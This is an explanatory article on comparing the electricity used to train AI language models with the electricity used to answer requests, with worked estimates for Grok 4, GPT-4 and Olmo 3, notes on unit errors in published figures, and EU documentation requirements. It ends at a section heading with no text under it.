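# Training Energy and Inference Energy in AI Models with Short Lives: How to Compare Them

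## What is being compared, and why it is measured in watt-hours

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use electricity in two ways. Developers first train a model by running a huge body of text through chips, which adjust the model's internal numbers until it predicts that text well. People then send requests to the finished model, and answering each one, which engineers call inference, takes much less computing than training did. Both happen in data centres, on much the same kinds of chip. Which uses more electricity depends heavily on how much a model is used before its developer replaces it, and developers now often replace models within months.

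Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, puts the training of a recent leading model at around 100 septillion calculations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) and a chatbot response at roughly 100 trillion, a ratio of about a trillion to one. Energy estimates give about the same ratio. Epoch AI, the research group that Ostrovsky writes for, estimates that training Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took 310 GWh, and that a typical ChatGPT request to the older model GPT-4o takes about 0.3 Wh. The close match is partly luck, since those are different companies' models, but the order of magnitude is useful to remember.

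Training is a single block of energy. Once the run ends, the developer has used that electricity, whether a billion people go on to use the model or nobody does. Inference starts at zero on release day and accumulates for as long as the model answers requests. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) puts this as a sum:

total energy = training energy + inference energy in every period of the model's service life

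Training energy stops changing at release while inference energy keeps growing, so a heavily used model eventually reaches a crossover point, where the two are equal.

### Power, energy and load factor

Power is the rate at which a machine uses electricity, measured in watts. Energy is the amount it uses over a period of time, measured in watt-hours. A 10 W bulb uses 10 Wh in an hour, and a 1,000 W microwave oven uses the same amount in 36 seconds. The same distinction applies to power stations. *Capacity factor*, an explainer from the engineering association IEEE, gives a plant's capacity in megawatts and its generation in megawatt-hours.

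Getting from one to the other takes a single rule:

energy = rated power × load factor × hours

Rated power is the equipment's maximum draw, and load factor is its average draw divided by that maximum. Electropedia's *load factor* (1973), part of the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard vocabulary, defines the term and warns against using it without stating which demand and period it refers to. A worked case shows why the warning is needed.

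Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, measured the power draw of servers at the National Laboratory of the Rockies in Colorado ten times a second. Each server had four Nvidia H100 chips. They then simulated a year of answering requests at a 1 MW site, using daily and weekly traffic patterns published by Microsoft. With 60% of the servers busy on average, the site drew 0.53 MW on average and 0.80 MW at its peak. Over the 8,760 hours of a year, it used 4.6 GWh, while multiplying its rated power by the same hours gives 8.8 GWh, nearly double. The load factor is 53% relative to the rated power and 66% relative to the peak, so a reported load factor is hard to interpret without knowing which one was used.

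Load factor also differs from the share of servers that are busy. With 20% of servers busy, the simulated site averaged 0.26 MW, because an idle server still drew 420 W of its rated 3,520 W. With 80% busy, it averaged only 0.66 MW, because busy servers rarely drew their full rated power.

Published comparisons often leave out the load factor. On its website, the International Energy Agency (IEA) equates a data centre's power demand of 100 MW with the energy that 100,000 households use as electricity in a year. This holds if the centre runs at full power all year and each household uses 8.8 MWh. Ostrovsky puts an American household's use at about 29 kWh a day, or 10.6 MWh a year. At that rate and a load factor of 53%, the centre would use only as much electricity as about 44,000 households.

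Training and inference estimates based on chip or server ratings also need a correction for the electricity the building uses for cooling and loses in converting the supply. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines power usage effectiveness (PUE) as the facility's energy divided by the computing equipment's energy, both measured over the same reporting period. According to the IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026), the best large sites achieve a PUE of about 1.1 to 1.2, and older or company-run ones 1.5 to 1.7. The simulated site's 4.6 GWh excludes cooling. At a PUE of 1.2 it becomes 5.6 GWh, and at 1.6 it becomes 7.4 GWh. A comparison that includes this overhead for training but not for inference can therefore greatly overstate training energy relative to inference energy.

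### Why watts cannot settle the comparison

A large training run draws fairly steady power. Mughees and colleagues describe thousands of chips running at or near rated power for several days to several months, with sharp dips lasting seconds while the chips synchronise or save their progress. The load from inference depends on when people send requests. In the simulation by Vercellino and colleagues, demand rose after nine in the morning, fell after ten at night and was lower at weekends, so there is no obvious hour at which a power reading would represent inference as a whole.

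The size of the swings is less clear. *Unlocking AI Data Center Interconnection Capacity* (2026) gives load factors of 98.7% for training and 92.3% for inference, which would make the two nearly alike. Those figures come from synthetic profiles, generated with a load-shape tool because measured profiles were lacking. The peak-to-average ratios in the simulation by Vercellino and colleagues imply load factors between 49% and 83% for inference, depending on how busy the site is. That simulation covers only one small site running one model, but it is the better guide because it uses server measurements and real traffic patterns.

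The bigger problem with comparing watts is that they leave out duration. *Olmo 3* (2025), a paper from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, reports that about 56 days passed between the start of training and the evaluation of its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, on a cluster of 1,024 H100 chips. (Parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts.) After release, the team trained an improved version for another 21 days on 224 chips. If every chip drew the same power, the extra training needed 22% of the original run's watts but only 8% of its watt-hours, because it ran for less time.

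A study of whether Brazil and Mexico could train their own national models shows the same thing with the formulas laid out. Malagon, Ulloa Ruiz and colleagues (2025), in *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South*, fix the amount of calculation at roughly that of DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, and ask what it would take to finish in 90 days or in 150, on H100 chips or on the older A100. They calculate two quantities for each case:

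peak load in MW = number of chips × watts per chip × PUE ÷ 1,000,000

energy in MWh = the same product × days × 24 ÷ 1,000,000

The watts per chip include an adjustment to the chip's rating, and the PUE is 1.3. Neither formula includes a load factor, so both effectively assume a load factor of 100%, meaning that every chip draws full power the whole time.

Stretching the schedule from 90 to 150 days lets 40% fewer chips do the same work. Power falls by 40% and the hours rise by two thirds, so the energy used stays the same.

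| Chips and schedule | Energy | Power that this energy implies |
|---|---|---|
| H100, 90 days | 893 MWh | 0.41 MW |
| H100, 150 days | 893 MWh | 0.25 MW |
| A100, 90 days | 3,271 MWh | 1.51 MW |
| A100, 150 days | 3,271 MWh | 0.91 MW |

By the formulas in Malagon and colleagues' study, the H100 run uses the same energy whether it takes 90 or 150 days, and their cost table lists the same electricity bill for both schedules. But the text concludes that longer schedules reduce total consumption, and it gives both 0.41 MW and about 0.3 GWh for the 150-day run. Those figures are inconsistent, since 0.41 MW for 150 days would be almost 1.5 GWh. The 0.41 MW is the power drawn in the 90-day run.

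Watts matter for whether a site's grid connection can support a training run. Malagon and colleagues take 1 MW as the practical limit for an urban site without extra permits or grid works, and the slower A100 schedule stays under that limit while the faster one does not. A longer run can therefore fit a smaller grid connection, but it does not reduce the total energy used, which is what has to be compared with the energy used over months of answering requests.

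### When average watts are legitimate

Comparing watts is fine if both figures are averages over the same period, because the hours cancel and the ratio of the average powers equals the ratio of the energies.

Epoch AI reported in August 2025 that the largest training runs exceeded 100 MW and that many runs lasted over 100 days. As a hypothetical example of realistic size, suppose a run draws 100 MW for exactly 100 days, and the resulting model then serves requests for a year at an average of 30 MW. Training uses 240 GWh and the year of service uses 263 GWh, so inference uses slightly more energy even though training draws more than three times as much power. Averaged over the same 365 days as the service, the training energy comes to 27 MW, which can fairly be compared with 30 MW. If the developer withdraws the model after six months, inference uses only 131 GWh, well below the training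 total, although the original figures of 100 MW and 30 MW are unchanged.

The same Epoch AI analysis uses watts legitimately when it estimates that training, experiments and inference each accounted for roughly a third of the world's AI power demand in 2025. All three ran at the same time on the same stock of chips, so the split of power is also the split of energy over that period.

### Gigawatts per hour, and other slips

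Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT 5 power consumption could be as much as eight times higher* reports a University of Rhode Island estimate that OpenAI's GPT-5 used an average of just over 18 Wh per request. At ChatGPT's reported 2.5 billion requests a day, that is 45 GWh a day. For comparison, the article says a modern nuclear plant produces "between 1 and 1.6 GW of electricity per reactor per hour".

A watt is already a rate, so "per hour" is wrong after it. Gigawatts per hour would describe how fast a power station's output rises or falls. The reactor delivers 1 to 1.6 GW, which is 1 to 1.6 GWh each hour, or 24 to 38 GWh a day. A writer who puts "per hour" after watts meant either watts or watt-hours, and readers can tell which only by checking the surrounding arithmetic.

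Turning the daily energy into average power makes a good exercise:

45 GWh ÷ 24 hours = 1.875 GW, or about 1.9 GW

On the article's own reactor sizes that is the output of between one and two reactors. The article has two to three.

The converted figure is still uncertain because the Rhode Island researchers timed responses from outside and had to guess which hardware produced them. OpenAI's *Environmental Impact of AI* (2025) cites about 0.3 Wh per request for GPT-4o, an older and lighter model. At that rate, the same 2.5 billion requests would use 0.75 GWh a day, an average of 31 MW, which is a sixtieth of the total based on the Rhode Island estimate.

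The other common mistake is a factor of a thousand, from writing TWh for GWh or the reverse. Converting the prefixes one step at a time and checking the result against a known total helps prevent it. In an IEA example that assumes a deliberately high 1 Wh per request, 10 billion requests a day use 10 GWh a day, which is 3,650 GWh, or 3.65 TWh, over 365 days (the IEA gives "roughly 3.6"). Writing 3,650 TWh instead would imply that chatbots use more than seven times the electricity that all the world's data centres used in 2025, which the IEA puts at 485 TWh. Similarly, writing 310 TWh instead of 310 GWh for training Grok 4 would make it nearly two thirds of that world total.

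Errors that make a number too small are easier to miss, because people rarely question a small number. If the IEA's result had been 3.65 GWh a year, it would have been less than the 10 GWh that the same requests use in one day. About 345 American homes use 3.65 GWh in a year.

### One model, one developer's year, or the whole industry

With the units in order, "does inference use more than training?" can still mean at least three things, and the answers differ.

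The comparison may be between the energy used to train one model and the energy that model uses to answer requests. The result then depends almost entirely on how many requests the model receives. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (2025) estimates that OLMo 2 7B, a small open model, would have to answer 20.9 billion requests to use as much energy as its training did. That would take 57 years at a million requests a day, or a little over eight days at ChatGPT's reported traffic.

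The question may be about all the computing one developer's chips did in a year, divided between making models and running them. This includes work that was never released. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, 2026) estimates that developing the Olmo 3 family used about 12.3 GWh, with experiments, failed runs and similar work accounting for 82% of the computing. A yearly account also often compares training and inference for different models, since much of a year's inference comes from models trained the year before, and much of its training is for models to be released the year after. If the company is growing fast, training therefore makes up a larger share of the yearly account than it would over the life of any one model.

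The question may also be about the whole industry, which combines heavily used models with models that hardly anyone uses. Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 is of this kind, and it divides the total equally among training, experiments and inference. The IEA also made an industry-wide judgement in April 2026, that the balance had "already shifted decisively from training to inference", but it gave no percentage. Under Epoch AI's estimate, either half or a third can be correct for inference's share, depending on whether inference is compared with training alone or with training and experiments together.

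None of these answers applies to another scope. Inference can account for a large share of the industry's energy use even if a developer retires a particular model long before its requests have used as much energy as its training.

### What the calculation needs

For a single model, which is where a short life matters most directly, the calculation needs four inputs: the training energy, the energy per request, the number of requests, and the service life. The last three combine:

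inference energy = energy per request × average requests per day × days in service

The average has to cover the whole service life, because multiplying the busiest day's traffic by the number of days until retirement will overstate the total. Requests also differ in how much energy they use. According to the IEA, making a video or having a model carry out a long task on its own can take hundreds or thousands of times the energy of a simple text answer. The comparison counts only operating electricity, not the energy used to manufacture the chips and construct the buildings.

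Published figures for the energy used per message may already include some of the energy used in training. Ostrovsky estimates that a 100-word message to a free chatbot uses 0.6 Wh, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. That is a reasonable estimate of a message's total energy use, but it is the wrong input for this formula because it would count part of the training energy on both sides of the comparison.

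Companies have begun to disclose energy per request, though inconsistently. The IEA quotes 0.24 Wh from Google for a median text prompt and 0.34 Wh from OpenAI for an average one. Outsiders mostly have to estimate training energy from the number of chips, their power draw and the length of the run.

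## Estimating the energy of a final training run

The final training run produced the released model. It includes pre-training on a huge body of text and the post-training that turns the result into a usable assistant. A meter reading is the most reliable measure of the energy used. Without one, an outsider can estimate the energy from GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour) or, less reliably, from the number of calculations.

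### Metered energy

The formula for a meter on the servers is:

training energy = sum of (measured power × length of each interval) × PUE

A meter on the building's supply already includes cooling and conversion losses, so its readings don't need to be multiplied by PUE. A meter on a server excludes these, as well as the energy used by the switches that connect servers. Multiplying the server readings by PUE accounts for cooling and conversion losses but not for the switches, because PUE counts switches as computing equipment.

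*Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (2024) reports the power draw of one 10.2 kW-rated server with eight H100 chips. The server peaked at 8.4 kW in a stress test and drew a median of 7.9 kW, or 77% of its rating, while training a Llama model. That median is 0.99 kW per chip, including the rest of the server. One server is a small sample, and unlike a server in a large run, it does not have to wait for thousands of others.

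### GPU-hours

Without a meter, the calculation starts from the chips:

training energy = GPU-hours × rated power per chip × allowance for other hardware × PUE × load factor

Multiplying the number of chips by the hours they ran gives GPU-hours. In *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising*, Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2025) consider this the most reliable method, but they found both numbers for only 131 of the 897 models in Epoch AI's database. The method misses any chips or hours that the developer did not report, such as time lost to restarts.

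Many published calculations use a shorter formula that multiplies only GPU-hours, chip power and PUE. *Made in Hungary* (Osváth, Molnár and colleagues, 2026) applies it to Racka-4B, a small Hungarian model trained for 287 hours on 64 A100 chips. At 400 W per chip and a PUE of 1.1, the run uses 8.08 MWh. Converted to carbon, this result is within 3.5% of the figure that Racka's developers reported. The match is only limited evidence for the formula, because the developers did not explain their method and both calculations may have left out the rest of the server. Applying the allowances for other hardware and load factor that Epoch AI uses for Grok 4 raises the estimate to about 12 MWh.

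Estimates for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, range from 32.8 to 42 GWh when they start from similar inputs. Morand and colleagues take 57 million A100-hours, add the processors and memory of a typical server and a PUE of 1.2, and get 32.8 GWh. Applying Epoch AI's Grok 4 allowances to the same hours gives 42 GWh. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper that EPRI, the American power research institute, produced with Epoch AI, describes a 22 MW cluster running for 90 to 100 days, which at a load factor of 75% is 36 to 40 GWh. These estimates are close enough for most purposes, but all three rest on second-hand reports about OpenAI's chips and are wrong if those reports are wrong.

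### The number of calculations

Engineers count a model's training in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single arithmetic steps. Turning FLOP into GPU-hours takes one more formula, and the result then goes into the one above:

GPU-hours = training FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second per chip × utilisation × 3,600)

When a developer does not publish the training FLOP, outsiders can often estimate it as 6 × parameters × training tokens, counting only the active parameters if the model uses just some of them on each token. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its model database, also describes a fallback for models with almost no published details, which is to infer the FLOP from benchmark scores.

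Utilisation, the share of a chip's peak calculating speed that a training run achieves, is the weak point of estimating energy from FLOP. Epoch AI puts it at 30% to 50% for large runs and EPRI at 30% to 40%. Morand and colleagues arrived at about 27% by comparing models for which they could calculate GPU-hours both ways. Between 27% and 50%, the same FLOP total gives energy figures that differ by a factor of nearly two. GPU-hours are therefore a better basis for estimating energy, because they don't require a guess at utilisation. Working back from hardware to FLOP does require that guess, so Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it wants FLOP.

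Utilisation is easy to confuse with load factor, which is average power as a share of rated power. EPRI gives 30% to 40% for utilisation and about 70% for load factor. Both can be true of the same cluster because a chip waiting for data still draws a lot of power. Multiplying rated power and running time by a utilisation of 35%, instead of by the load factor, gives about half the true energy.

A FLOP total calculated from parameters and tokens also leaves out work repeated after a crash. It may leave out post-training too, since Epoch AI's database records fine-tuning in a separate column.

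### Grok 4, line by line

Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 uses the GPU-hours method, and Epoch AI publishes every factor.

| Factor | Value | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| H100-hours × rated power per chip | 246 million × 700 W | 172 GWh |
| Other computing hardware | × 2.03 | 350 GWh |
| PUE | × 1.2 | 419 GWh |
| Average load | × 0.75 | 315 GWh |

Epoch AI rounds the result to 310 GWh. At the same 75% average load, the chips account for only 129 GWh of that, so the total depends heavily on how much the estimator adds for everything else.

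The 700 W figure is the chip's specification, so it is more solid than the 246 million hours, which are based on what xAI disclosed about the previous model, Grok 3, and an assumption about how much xAI scaled up for Grok 4. In the next table, one factor changes at a time and the rest stay at Epoch AI's values.

| Factor | Range tried | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Other computing hardware | 1.82 to 2.14 | 282 to 332 GWh |
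| PUE | 1.08 to 1.3 | 283 to 341 GWh |
| Average load | 0.70 to 0.77 | 294 to 323 GWh |
| H100-hours | 281 to 468 million | 359 to 599 GWh |

The low end for other hardware is an eight-chip server's power rating divided by the combined rating of its chips. The high end is based on EPRI's figure of 1,500 W per H100 in large clusters. The PUE range runs from the 2025 value in Epoch AI's database formula to the top of EPRI's range for modern AI data centres. The load range runs from EPRI's 70% to the metered server's 77%. The range of hours comes from the FLOP method, with utilisation of 50% for the low end and 30% for the high end.

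The number of GPU-hours has by far the largest effect on the estimate. With the other three factors all at their lowest or all at their highest values, the total stays between 237 and 369 GWh. Measurements from the metered server support this part of the estimate. At 0.99 kW per chip and a PUE of 1.2, 246 million GPU-hours use 292 GWh, excluding the switches between servers.

The product of the overheads also varies less than the individual overheads do. For newer Nvidia systems, Epoch AI uses 1.53 for the rest of the server, 1.14 for other computing equipment and a peak PUE of 1.4. These multiply to 2.44, the same as 2.03 × 1.2. Combining 2.03 from one set with 1.4 from the other would give 2.84 and overstate the energy by about a sixth.

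### Checking the hours against the FLOP

*Power & grid demand*, a dashboard that republishes Epoch AI's data, lists Grok 4 at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the largest training run in its table. An H100 can perform at most 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, the format that developers used for most recent models. If 246 million hours were enough for the whole run, the utilisation was:

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (246 million × 3,600 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴) = 57%

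That is higher than any of the typical ranges. At a more ordinary 35%, the same FLOP would take about 400 million hours and 513 GWh.

So either the hours are too low, or the FLOP total is too high, or xAI did some of the work in a faster number format. EPRI notes that DeepSeek and Nvidia had already trained models at least partly in 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles a chip's theoretical speed. If Grok 4's training was entirely 8-bit, it would fit into 246 million hours at a utilisation of only 29%, and the usual utilisation of 30% to 50% would put the energy used between 180 and 300 GWh.

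xAI had enough time to train Grok 4 for either 246 million or 400 million chip-hours, so the dates don't help us choose between the two estimates. It finished pre-training Grok 3 in early January and released Grok 4 in July. On 200,000 chips, the lower estimate takes 51 days and the higher one 83. EPRI reports that xAI had expanded its Memphis site to 200,000 chips by May 2025, though it is unclear how many were running when xAI trained Grok 4.

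Even if the hours and the FLOP had agreed, that would not have proved much, because Epoch AI bases both largely on the same public statements from xAI, which it calls "often vague". Epoch AI reports significant uncertainty but gives no range for the 310 GWh. It does give ranges for the FLOP figures in its database, which it grades by confidence. The best grade, "confident", means a 90% chance of being within a factor of three either way. The next grade allows a factor of ten, and "speculative", the grade Epoch AI gives GPT-4, allows a factor of about 31.

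An uncertainty of a factor of three is probably too pessimistic for Grok 4's energy, since estimates that assume 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic at normal utilisation range from 180 to 600 GWh. But the second digit of the 310 GWh estimate means very little. Anyone comparing training with inference should also try 200 and 600 GWh, and be wary of a conclusion that holds only at 310.

### Two carbon figures for one run

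Stanford HAI's widely quoted *AI Index Report 2026* estimates that training Grok 4 emitted 72,816 tons of CO₂ equivalent. Epoch AI's figure is more than twice as high, at about 154,000 tons. It comes from multiplying the unrounded energy estimate of 315 GWh by 0.49 kg per kWh, an emissions rate for natural gas, which powered the Memphis site.

Stanford HAI's chapter does not show how it calculated its figure of 72,816 tons. At Epoch AI's carbon rate, that corresponds to 149 GWh. For 315 GWh to produce the same tonnage, the electricity would have to emit only 0.23 kg per kWh, which is implausibly low for a site running on gas. The gap therefore probably comes mostly from different energy estimates.

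Stanford HAI may have counted only the chips and assumed that they ran at full rated power throughout. That would be 172 GWh, which at 0.423 kg per kWh gives 72,841 tons, almost exactly the published number for Grok 4. The match makes this explanation plausible but doesn't confirm it, because a free choice of carbon rate can make almost any energy total fit. The explanation also fits GPT-4 less well, which the index lists at 5,184 tons. Morand and colleagues attribute about 12,200 tons to the electricity for that run, using the average American power mix at roughly 0.37 kg per kWh. At that rate, 5,184 tons would be 14 GWh, less than the 23 GWh that the chips alone would use at rated power over 57 million chip-hours.

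The index's other training estimates include 588 tons for GPT-3, 597 for DeepSeek-V3, 8,930 for Llama 3.1 405B and 59,200 for Grok 3. These emissions figures are a poor guide to relative energy use, because a model trained on cleaner electricity gets a lower figure for the same energy. Dividing the tons by an assumed carbon rate can easily give an energy estimate that is off by a factor of two.

### Four thousand Americans are not four thousand homes

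Epoch AI also expresses Grok 4's training energy as the number of people it could supply. In Ostrovsky's version, it would "power a town of 4,000 Americans for a year". The calculation divides all the energy used in the American economy, 94 quadrillion BTU a year, among 340 million people. Each person's share is about 81 MWh, which includes petrol, heating fuel and the energy that factories use, as well as household electricity. Dividing Grok 4's 310 GWh by 81 MWh gives 3,800 people, or 4,000 after rounding.

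Misquoting the comparison as "the electricity of 4,000 homes", an easy mistake, understates the energy used to train Grok 4 by a factor of about seven. At Ostrovsky's own figure of about 10.6 MWh per household per year, 4,000 homes would use 42 GWh in a year, while the electricity used to train Grok 4 would supply about 29,000 homes for a year.

Even the correct version is slightly inconsistent, because the national total includes heat lost in power stations, while the 310 GWh includes only the electricity they produced. Including those losses in the run's figure too would raise the equivalent number of Americans. Epoch AI's comparison with wind power avoids the problem because both figures are for electricity. At 10 GWh per turbine per year, the run used the annual output of 31 turbines.

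Some comparisons are accurate but tell the reader almost nothing. Stanford HAI notes that Grok 4's 72,816 tons of emissions are more than the 63 tons an average car emits in its lifetime, but they equal the lifetime emissions of more than 1,100 cars.

### Newer models

Grok 4, released in July 2025, is still the standard example. In late November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, an index of its work on the subject, listed no energy estimate for a 2026 frontier model.

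Poleg's *Frontier training power draw* charts the record power draw for a training run in Epoch AI's database, which was still just over 100 MW in August 2026. This probably reflects missing data more than a real plateau, since Stanford HAI reports that power figures are unavailable for many of the newest models. Poleg describes the values as average draw, but they are peaks, because Epoch AI calculates them from rated power with no load factor, according to its guide. Multiplying them by the length of a run without applying a load factor of about 0.75 would overstate the energy by about a third.

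The energy of a 2026 training run can be roughly estimated by extrapolation. EPRI's forecast starts from about 100 MW in early 2025 and grows by a factor of 2.2 to 2.9 a year, which implies 220 to 290 MW in early 2026. At a load factor of 75%, a 100-day run of that size would use 400 to 520 GWh. This estimate follows a trend, and a particular model's training run could use more or less energy.

### What EU regulators can ask for

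Developers know these numbers far better than outsiders do. Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document energy consumption, according to *Energy and resource efficiency*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. A provider that does not know the figure may estimate it from the computing resources it used.

The details are in the *Model Documentation Form*, part of the code of practice that developers can sign to show how they comply. The form specifies who may receive each item.

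| Item | EU AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training energy in MWh, with the method | Yes | Yes | No |
| Training time | Days and chip-days | Broad range only | No |
| Training FLOP | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No |
| FLOP for a benchmark inference task | Yes | Yes | No |
| Inference energy | Not on the form | Not on the form | Not on the form |

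"Yes" here means that the developer provides the information on request. National authorities must request it through the AI Office, which must give a legal basis and purpose and may ask only for what is strictly necessary. Confidentiality rules apply to whatever the developer provides, and the form has no column for the public. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that signatories should keep the documentation for at least ten years, and that free, open-source models without systemic risk are exempt.

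The AI Office could use a developer's chip-days and FLOP to check its energy figure the way outsiders check Grok 4's, with much better inputs. It would still have to read the method closely, because the form does not specify whether training energy means the energy used by the chips, the servers or the whole building. For Grok 4, the figure ranges from 129 to 315 GWh depending on which is counted. A developer may also enter "N/A" if its computing or hardware supplier withholds critical information, as long as the developer describes what is missing. Bundesnetzagentur says the technical standards for documenting energy use are not yet available.

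The form leaves out more about inference than about training. Its benchmark entry covers a task the developer chooses, such as generating 100,000 tokens on stated hardware, and it has no entry for energy per request or the number of requests. Even with a complete form, a regulator could not work out when the total energy used for a model's inference exceeds the energy used to train it.

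## Adding experiments, failed runs and unreleased models

A final training run comes after months of other work that also uses chips. Engineers train small models to predict how a large one will behave, compare mixtures of training text, and tune hyperparameters, the settings that control how training proceeds. They abandon runs that crash or turn out badly. Developers also use existing models to write synthetic data, which is text for training later models, and they finish some models that they never release. Development energy is the total energy used for all of this work, including the final run.

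Outsiders can rarely calculate that total. The most detailed public account covers Olmo 3, the Allen Institute for AI's open model family, whose total energy use was more than six times that of its final runs.

### What it took to make Olmo 3

The family comes in two sizes, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Each size has an Instruct version, which answers directly, and a Think version, which writes out long reasoning first. Morrison started from the power draw of individual chips, logged more than once a second, then multiplied it by 1.74 to account for the rest of the servers and the network, and by a PUE of 1.2. The combined multiplier is 2.09, so slightly more than half of each total is estimated rather than measured.

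| Part of the work | Chip-hours | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Final runs for all the released models | 1.49 million | 1.95 GWh |
| Experiments and failed runs | 6.85 million | 8.3 GWh |
| Generating synthetic data | 4.87 million, on slower chips | 2.0 GWh |
| Total | 13.2 million | 12.3 GWh |

Morrison reports the experiments and the synthetic data in tons of CO₂. Converting tons to watt-hours is usually risky, but it is less risky here because the paper gives its carbon rate, 0.332 kg per kWh, and the three parts add up to the published 12.3 GWh.

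The figure for synthetic data is the weakest. The team generated that data on the Frontier supercomputer, and the paper assumes that each processor drew 200 W on average. That assumption gives the published tonnage only if Frontier has the same overheads and carbon rate as the team's own cluster in Texas.

Experiments used 68.5% of the chip-hours in pre-training, 97.5% in the stage where the team tested data mixtures, and more than 91% in every stage of post-training. Pre-training has the lowest share because its final runs are so large. The 32-billion-parameter pre-training run alone used 1.42 GWh, nearly three quarters of the energy of all the final runs. A final post-training run can be tiny by comparison, but the team tried many versions before choosing one.

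### Earlier measurements

The same institute had measured its previous models a year earlier. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*, from 2025, reports 459 MWh for 813 experimental runs and 913 MWh for the full training runs that followed. It describes both figures as lower bounds because the team measured the energy used by the chips but not by the rest of the servers.

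Experiments therefore used half as much energy as full training, or a third of the combined total. Morrison's 2026 paper overstates this earlier result as about 50% of total computing, so the increase between the two studies is larger than the paper suggests. With synthetic data left out, experiments' share of the energy rose from 33% to 81%.

The 913 MWh also includes 84 MWh for several models that the institute trained for internal experiments and never released. Most of that was for one 7-billion-parameter model. These models don't count as final runs under the definitions used here, and reclassifying them raises the share of energy used for anything other than released models from 33% to 40%.

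*A Holistic Assessment of the Carbon Footprint of Noor* (Lakim, Almazrouei and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar figure for an even older case, an Arabic model project that was then still under way. The project used 59 MWh, 30% of it for work other than training the main models, including data storage and the researchers' laptops.

Morrison attributes the jump for Olmo 3 to the number of stages in modern training. A developer that only pre-trains has one main round of experiments, while the Olmo 3 team had at least six. This explanation is sensible, but the comparison covers only one institute, and a non-profit that publishes its research may experiment more or less than a company would.

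### Why the Think model needed 17 times as much post-training energy

Post-training the 32-billion-parameter Think model used 98.5 MWh, compared with 5.7 MWh for the Instruct version. Nearly all of the difference comes from reinforcement learning, in which the model repeatedly attempts problems and is trained to favor whatever led to correct answers. One group of chips runs the model to generate attempts, and another uses the attempts to update the model.

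| Stage of 32B post-training | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, generating attempts | 85.8 MWh | 3.6 MWh |
| Reinforcement learning, updating the model | 12.1 MWh | 0.8 MWh |
| Other stages | 0.5 MWh | 1.3 MWh |
| Total | 98.5 MWh | 5.7 MWh |

The Olmo 3 reasoning models' attempts averaged more than 10,000 tokens each, and the Think model trained for more steps than Instruct. In total, the chips that updated the model processed 18.7 billion tokens for Think, 33 times the 0.56 billion for Instruct. These chips were idle about three quarters of the time because generating the attempts took so long. They drew only 130 to 220 W, while the chips that generated the attempts drew about 600 W.

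The ratio of 17 does not apply to reasoning models in general. For the 7-billion-parameter pair it is only 1.8, with 8.5 MWh for Think and 4.6 MWh for Instruct. The chips generating tokens for the small Instruct model used two thirds as much energy as those for the small Think model, but produced only about a thirteenth as many tokens. The Instruct chips were probably underused much of the time. If so, the ratio depends on how well the engineers matched the chips to the work as well as on how long the model reasons.

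The factor of 17 also leaves out the energy used to train the base model that both versions share. That model took 1,515 MWh, including a round of training on worked reasoning examples. Adding it to each version gives 1,613 MWh for Think and 1,520 MWh for Instruct, a difference of 6%. For Olmo 3, reasoning greatly increased the energy used in a small part of the final run but didn't change the total very much. A developer that does far more reinforcement learning relative to pre-training would see a bigger effect.

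### What companies spend on final runs

Large AI companies don't publish accounts like the one for Olmo 3, but some figures for their spending on computing are available. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), an Epoch AI analysis from March, compares that spending with the estimated cost of the final runs at three companies.

| Company | Period of spending | R&D computing | Share for final runs |
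|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu matched each period's spending with the models released one quarter later, because a company pays for computing some months before a release. For most of the final runs, they converted the training FLOP into chip-hours and multiplied these by a rental price.

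For the two Chinese companies, the article assumes utilisation of 15% to 35% for most training and a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Its estimates come from 50,000 simulations, with values drawn from distributions based on those ranges. It assumes lower utilisation for reinforcement learning, but the range is 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix.

Denain and Wu say the error bars on all three shares are wide. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which they estimate cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo family, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% range of 6.4% to 23.5%. That is a lower bound, because they could remove Hailuo's final runs but not the research behind them. Z.ai's share may be too high, since its disclosed spending covers rented computing but not research on hardware it owns.

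OpenAI's $5 billion comes from press reports of documents the company showed investors in September 2024, so spending for the last quarter of that year is a projection. Epoch AI breaks the total down into $3 billion for training and $2 billion for research. The reports put research at $1 billion, a cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed this meant two years and doubled the figure. If it meant three, the total would be $6 billion and the final runs' share would be 8%.

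The cost of the final runs is uncertain too. For the largest, GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumes 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days. With the price range above, the run would cost $130 million if every value were at its low end and $1.2 billion if every value were at its high end. Both extremes are unlikely, but final runs could easily be 6% or 15% of OpenAI's R&D spending. Even so, the estimates would have to be far off for final runs to be the majority of R&D spending at any of the three companies.

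### From a share of spending to a share of energy

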